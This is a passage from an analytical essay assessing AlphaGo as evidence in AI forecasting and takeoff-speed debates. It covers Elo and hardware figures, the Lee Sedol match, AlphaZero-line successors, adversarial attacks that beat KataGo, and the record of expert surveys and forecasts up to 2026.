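| Program | Processors | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead in points | Lead in dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |
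| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 921 | 4.0 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 | 4.4 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 | 5.4 |

Hardware clearly mattered, but most of the gain came from the second GPU. It added 557 points, more than twice what AlphaGo gained in going from 8 GPUs to 176. With only one GPU, the search's 40 parallel threads probably had to wait for the networks' outputs. The two-GPU version won 41% of its games against the eight-GPU version. A single machine with two GPUs already had about two-thirds of the cluster's lead over Crazy Stone, so the one-GPU figure that Brundage stressed is unusually low. Even the one-GPU version's lead implies that it would win about 81% of games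 against Crazy Stone.

Hardware also added little strength without the networks. When DeepMind removed both networks and ran only the tree search and rollouts on the same 48 processors, AlphaGo's rating fell to 1,457, which was 472 points below Crazy Stone's. This result understates the old method's strength, because DeepMind's rollouts contained less hand-written Go knowledge than those of the best rival programs. The effects of the hardware and the networks are also hard to separate, because only the networks needed the GPUs. A cleaner test would have been to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a large cluster, as Brundage suggested, or to compare AlphaGo with darkforest on equal hardware. The largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, but only 8 processors. If darkforest used similar hardware when it earned its 5-dan rank, a shortage of GPUs did not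 hold it back.

Brundage made a stronger argument when he wrote that AlphaGo would probably have been impossible ten or twenty years earlier, even with the same algorithms, because the hardware wasn't good enough. Cheap computation was available to everyone by 2015, though, so it explains why AlphaGo became possible around then but not why DeepMind was so far ahead of its rivals.

Data explains less of AlphaGo's success. Brundage suspected that the large collection of KGS games had helped, and he said it would be more impressive if DeepMind could train AlphaGo by self-play alone. But Clark and Storkey had also trained on human games, so access to such games did not set DeepMind apart. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded without human games, which showed that they weren't essential.

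Brundage put DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook, and several on DeepMind's team had years of experience in computer Go. He compared the project to Deep Blue, and wrote that he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari program to Go. This is a good reason to see AlphaGo as the product of a concentrated effort, but it makes the timing foreseeable only to someone who knew how large that effort was.

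In one remark, however, Brundage overstated what the networks could do. He wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed all existing programs that used it. The policy network trained on human games, playing without search, won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone and 55% against Pachi. It won every game against Zen, but the paper's confidence interval implies that they played only about nine. Brundage may have misread a sentence in the paper about AlphaGo without rollouts, a version that beat every other program but still used tree search.

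### How many years ahead of the trend?

The rough estimate that AlphaGo was four to five years ahead of the trend depends on its lead over Crazy Stone and on Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, and one of these figures is less reliable than the other.

The handicap games support the estimate of a four-dan lead. Amateurs conventionally treat one handicap stone as worth about one dan, and the four-stone games gave Crazy Stone the equivalent of three extra moves, or about three dan. AlphaGo still won 77% of them, close to the 79% expected from a one-dan advantage. This implies a total lead of about four dan, which agrees with the ratings. The same method gives about 4.4 dan for the games against Zen.

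The hardware figures are slightly less certain because DeepMind ran those tests at two seconds per move instead of the five in the main tournament. Crazy Stone may also be the wrong baseline. Zen19X briefly held a 7-dan rank, one dan above Crazy Stone's best, and measuring from that rank would reduce each figure by about a year.

The rate of progress is the weakest part of the argument. Zen was 5 dan in about 2011, and the best commercial programs were 6 dan in 2015. Because a rank covers a range of strengths, the gain over those four years could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two dan, which is less than half a dan a year. At that pace, a lead of 4.2 dan equals more than eight years of progress, close to Yudkowsky's "at least a decade". But darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months, and at that pace the lead equals less than a year or two. The estimate therefore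 depends on whether neural networks count as part of the trend or as a break from it. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", which is close to the middle of this range.

Brundage also used the hardware trend to forecast the Lee Sedol match. He plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of GPUs, extended the line to allow for longer thinking time, and arrived at about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. The forecast was right, but extending the line gave too optimistic an estimate, since going from 176 GPUs to 280 had added only 28 points. Brundage also knew that DeepMind was improving the program itself.

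Brundage agreed with Yudkowsky in one respect. Since hardware alone could take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, he suggested that human players span a fairly small range of possible skill, which a future AI might cross in one leap. He had seen something similar in Atari games, where AI was near human level only around 2014 and 2015. But Grace found that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Both can be true if the range from strong amateur to champion is narrow and the full human range is wide. Still, Grace's history is evidence against using Go as an example of AI rushing through the whole human range.

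### Go as one narrow task

After the Lee Sedol match, Brown University computer scientist Michael Littman called AlphaGo's victory "a relatively narrow achievement" in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016). AlphaGo was narrow even within Go. DeepMind had trained its value network for games in which White gets exactly 7.5 points of compensation, so the team had to use non-standard rules for its handicap games. Brundage granted that the training methods worked on many problems but described the progress so far as "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would have to apply what it learned on one task to others, which AlphaGo did not do.

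Robin Hanson made the fullest version of this argument in October 2017, in an exchange with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero. The exchange continued their 2008 debate about whether one AI system could "foom", meaning improve so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world put together. In that debate, Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

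Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program was further evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. By his account, Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge and trade in specialized parts to keep any one project from racing ahead. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it with a simpler design than the earlier AlphaGo's. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all humans, with no AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted this and had lost money betting against it, and he agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

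Hanson replied that the speed of progress on one task was irrelevant. He wrote that a system would need skills about as broad as the world economy to outgrow the world, and that AI progress averaged over all tasks had been slow. He had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms, which put lists in order, and linear regression, which makes predictions by fitting a straight line to data. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He argued that most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more is weak evidence that a handful of simple ones will eventually be enough.

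This is a strong reply to anyone who treats AlphaGo as a small version of general AI, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's observation that the design became simpler as it got stronger. One reader told Hanson that Go programs had once been the kind of complicated combination he described, and that a single learning method had replaced most of the parts. Another suggested checking whether AI systems kept gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complex, which one game couldn't show. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, pointed to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used one simple design and a lot of computation, and they beat many specialized programs on a wide range of tasks. That is much closer to the evidence needed to test Hanson's argument than anything AlphaGo did.

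### A game with little investment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be fast but fairly continuous, gave another reason not to generalize from Go. In a September 2021 dialogue with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. He argued that progress in Go could be fast because there had been "extremely little investment" in playing it better. When few people are working on a problem, the easy improvements are still available, and the first large team can make many of them at once. AlphaGo is therefore a model for one project suddenly gaining power over everyone else only if people are also neglecting the problem of gaining such power. Christiano doubted that they would, since the rewards would be enormous.

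The difference in team sizes supports the view that AlphaGo was foreseeable. Go had been a famous challenge for decades, but the programs AlphaGo overtook came from very small groups. Christiano proposed chess as a comparison, because people had worked on it much harder, and asked whether neural networks had caused a visible jump in the strength of chess programs. Yudkowsky guessed there would be one jump for Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's later programs, with slower progress in between, but said he had no strong opinion about chess.

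Yudkowsky gave a more general answer in an undated passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He argued that an earlier AI may have 19 of the 20 ideas a later one needs without having 95% of its ability. AlphaGo added very little to existing technology, he wrote, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". The history of its parts fits this description. Tree search dated from 2006 and move-predicting networks from 2014 or earlier, and the two together worked far better than either had alone.

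This counters the claim that AlphaGo couldn't have been a jump because every part of it had a precursor. It doesn't refute Christiano, who can accept that small technical steps sometimes produce large gains and still expect this to be rare where many well-funded teams are trying every step. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a step would go untried for long in a crowded field, and evidence from one thinly funded game isn't enough to settle it.

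It is also unclear how sudden the progress was inside DeepMind. Two questions on Issawiki are how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. Versions of AlphaGo with one part missing were rated between 2,077 and 2,416, above Crazy Stone and below the finished program. If DeepMind reached the final design through versions like these, its researchers may have seen steady improvement while everyone else saw a sudden jump, but the Nature paper doesn't include the dates when the program reached each level.

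## What the Lee Sedol match and the next ten years showed

If AlphaGo was a warning, we would expect its methods to have worked outside Go and AI advances to have kept arriving earlier than forecasters expected. If it was foreseeable and narrow, we would expect people who had read the Nature paper to have anticipated the result against Lee Sedol, and the methods to have stayed mostly within games.

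### Odds before the match

On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee, and those on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Neither figure had changed much since early February.

Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance, and he used this as an example of their failing. A reader looked up the two sites and called the claim false. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites, while he had meant only superforecasters. He added that he had bet his own money on the match, so he would be surprised if his memory were that bad. On Metaculus, a fairly large group had chosen 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters had given a higher probability.

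The disagreement matters because the two forecasts have very different Brier scores, 0.12 for 65% and 0.64 for 20% (lower is better). No record of what superforecasters believed as a group has resolved it, but the public forecasts don't show that people were surprised in March. The bigger surprise came in January, when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui.

Ratings published later give a rough idea of what the odds should have been. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the version that played Lee at 3,739. Lee's rating was about 3,500. The Elo formula turns each rating gap into a chance of winning one game, and the last column assumes the five games were independent.

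| AlphaGo version | Rating | Lead over Lee | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 3,144 | −356 | 11% | 1% |
| March 2016 | 3,739 | +239 | 80% | 94% |

A forecaster in February could have worked out only the first row. Even if the October version had been 500 points stronger than Fan Hui, the top of the plausible range, it would have had only about a 27% chance of winning the match. So the forecast depended on how much DeepMind had improved the program in five months, which nobody outside the company knew. On these numbers, a forecast of 65% implies being about 70% sure that DeepMind had made as large a gain as it did. A forecast of 20% implies being 20% sure of that, which was pessimistic but not foolish.

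DeepMind used the result against Lee to help calibrate its rating scale to human players, so the second row is not an independent check on the match. A 4–1 score by itself implies a rating lead of 241 points, almost the same as the lead in the table.

### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Lee had won 18 international titles.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would play it. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the famous "1 in 10,000" figure is the probability that the policy network trained on human games gave to a strong human choosing the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and said afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone turned out to be in exactly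 the right place about a hundred moves later.

The policy network gave move 37 a very low probability, so the move came from the search. In the formula from the Nature paper, a move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits has a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, but 0.5 after a million. A long search will therefore try such a move eventually, but will return to it only if the results are good. In ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a member of the AlphaGo team likewise argues that move 37 came from comparing lines of play and that people are wrong to call it machine intuition. This qualifies Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo as artificial intuition, at least for its best-known move.

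Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo's play deteriorated. David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the team's sightseeing the next day to look for a bug, but they found none, according to IT Brew (2025). "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move," the team member Ioannis Antonoglou told the site. Fortune (2016) reported that Lee said he wouldn't trade the win for anything in the world, and that Hassabis told reporters the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses.

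Antonoglou's joke leaves out the more worrying part. It is normal for a strong opponent to find a brilliant move, but the program could not cope with it. There was no faulty line of code to repair. The weakness was in what the program had learned, and that kind of weakness later proved very hard to remove.

### From Go to chess, Atari and mathematics

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, had no human games to learn from. It started from random play and used one network to do the work of both the policy network and the value network. In each position of a self-play game, the tree search produced a set of move probabilities π, usually better than the network's own probabilities p. The game's result z then showed whether the network's estimate v of the winner had been right. Training reduced the quantity

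(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner is far off. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The third keeps the weights θ small so that the network doesn't memorise its games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to copy.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips against 48. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185.

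In the same paper, the raw network, choosing moves without search, had a rating of 3,055, compared with 1,517 for the 2016 policy network, which was well below the old commercial programs. A program rated 3,055 would be expected to win about 70% of its games against Fan Hui. By 2017, then, a network could play at professional level without looking ahead, although it had needed search during training. Yudkowsky's claim that neural networks could acquire something like a master's intuition was premature for the program he was writing about but held for its successor.

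Silver and colleagues also found that switching to residual networks, which other researchers had developed for image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. So one of the largest single gains at Go came from work unrelated to Go. This supports the view that progress in general methods can suddenly improve performance on a particular task, and is evidence against treating progress in Go programs as a separate trend.

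AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. MuZero (2020) learned its own model of what would happen next instead of being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero at Go and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

Gains outside games have been smaller. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, reports that MuZero's approach improved the control of video compression at YouTube and the allocation of memory on chips by about 4% each. Versions of AlphaGo's method built for particular problems brought gains of 5–30% in areas such as chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting. Dean describes AlphaGo as a combination of existing methods "at a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering",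 and basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer's remark that it was a very simple program.

How much else to credit to AlphaGo is disputed. Hassabis says it made possible AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He also compares AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs, to AlphaGo looking for a move. Dean doubts that either system inherited its central ideas from AlphaGo, despite the names. Whether they inherited those ideas is the better test of whether the method generalised. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined, without self-play or a tree of moves. It benefited from the confidence, staff and money that AlphaGo brought, which matter historically but are little evidence that the algorithm generalised.

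Mathematics is the strongest evidence that AlphaGo's methods apply widely. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, combines a language model with AlphaZero's training and search. It writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. Like the rules of Go, a proof checker makes it possible to determine without error, and with almost no computation, whether the program has succeeded.

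This condition explains much of the pattern. The recipe worked well where a computer could score the result, and such problems turned out to include much more than board games. Brundage was right to call the early systems narrow, but they were narrow partly because they needed a reliable score, and researchers have found ways to supply one for mathematics and programming. Hassabis writes that Gemini, Google's general model, now uses some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't say which ones, and he has an obvious interest in drawing the connection.

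Hidden information took longer to overcome. The board game Stratego has rules that a child can learn, but players can't see which enemy piece is which. Ten years after AlphaGo, a program called Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself and needed a second network to guess the identities of the hidden pieces.

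### How people and weak programs beat KataGo

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that builds on AlphaGo Zero's methods and is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues published the first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for which they trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their first attack relied on a technicality about when the game ends, and Go players objected that this hardly counted. The second exploited a real flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

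The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked, less reliably, on other Go programs that had learned by self-play, which suggests that the flaw came from the training method rather than a mistake by KataGo's developers.

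Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to train KataGo on positions that showed the trick, the second was to train it against a succession of new attackers, and the third was to replace its network with a different design. Each helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three, usually with some variant of the ring.

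Yudkowsky's phrase from March 2016, "superhuman with bugs", describes this well. The program failed within the one narrow task it had mastered, and millions of practice games had not exposed the bugs. They therefore give little support to the argument that AI is harmless because it is narrow.

KataGo lost in a different way in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a series against it. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to call his win on 21 July the first by a human against KataGo, because Pelrine had beaten it repeatedly in 2023 and Shin had beaten it on 19 July.

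The meaning of the result depends on the match conditions, which favored Shin. He started each game with two handicap stones and had five hours, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The newspaper valued the handicap at about 17 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported an estimate that Shin was 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a 99% chance of winning. That percentage assumes that both sides go on to play like the program making the estimate. In the second game Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled part of the board quickly, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

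The organisers set the handicap and the clock to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). If they got it right, Shin would win a three-game series half the time, so the 2–1 score is weak evidence about whether he is stronger than they thought, and it doesn't show that people have caught up. The size of the handicap is more informative, because programs of this kind beat the 2016 AlphaGo in all of a hundred games, yet two stones and some extra time were enough to make the best human player competitive. A very large lead in Elo points can be a modest one in points on the board, which is a reason to be careful about using a program's rating to measure how far it has surpassed people.

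### Did experts expect AlphaGo's feat only in 2027?

A misreading of a survey led to the claim, often repeated since 2017, that AI experts had not expected a computer to beat the best Go players until about 2027. Such a forecast would have been much too late.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the future of AI. The survey ran in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee, and 352 people answered. Grace and colleagues asked about a harder feat in Go, which was when a program would defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. For comparison, they noted that Lee had probably played 50,000 games and AlphaGo about a hundred million. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034.

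The survey provides no evidence of what experts expected before AlphaGo, and it is too early to call its 2034 forecast wrong. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used nearly a hundred times as many games as the survey question allowed. If anything, the researchers surveyed shared the sceptics' view that AlphaGo had won by practising more than any human could.

The same group's later surveys are better evidence. Respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the median year for a 50% chance of each.

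| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The estimate for tasks hardly moved in the six years after AlphaGo, then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely used. Machine-learning researchers as a group don't seem to have changed their forecasts because of AlphaGo. The two columns also show how loosely people hold these dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two estimates should be close together, but they are about 70 to 100 years apart.

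### The forecasting record since then

Some of the 2016 forecasts were far too late. The median forecast was that a program would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 34 years, or 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. Other forecasts were too early. Respondents expected that within six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, but no robot could do that in 2022.

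The cleanest test of whether forecasters had improved comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and AI specialists for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%, and their median dates were 2035 and 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025, ten and five years before those dates. Coulom and Bostrom's predictions about Go had been eight years too late, so eight more years of evidence had not obviously made forecasters better at predicting such milestones.

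The institute's 2025 review found that, across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the questions are not independent tests. The forecasters expected faster progress on some climate technologies than took place, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The review found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw, so being late about the Olympiad doesn't tell us whose view of AI risk to trust.

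AI's results in mathematics in 2026 led some forecasters to move their dates again. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, rather than the results in mathematics.

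These revisions show that well-informed people came to believe their earlier dates were too late, but the revisions are also forecasts, so they can't show that those dates were wrong. In 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later, so part of the change reverses an earlier one. Not everyone has moved their dates as far. In a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.
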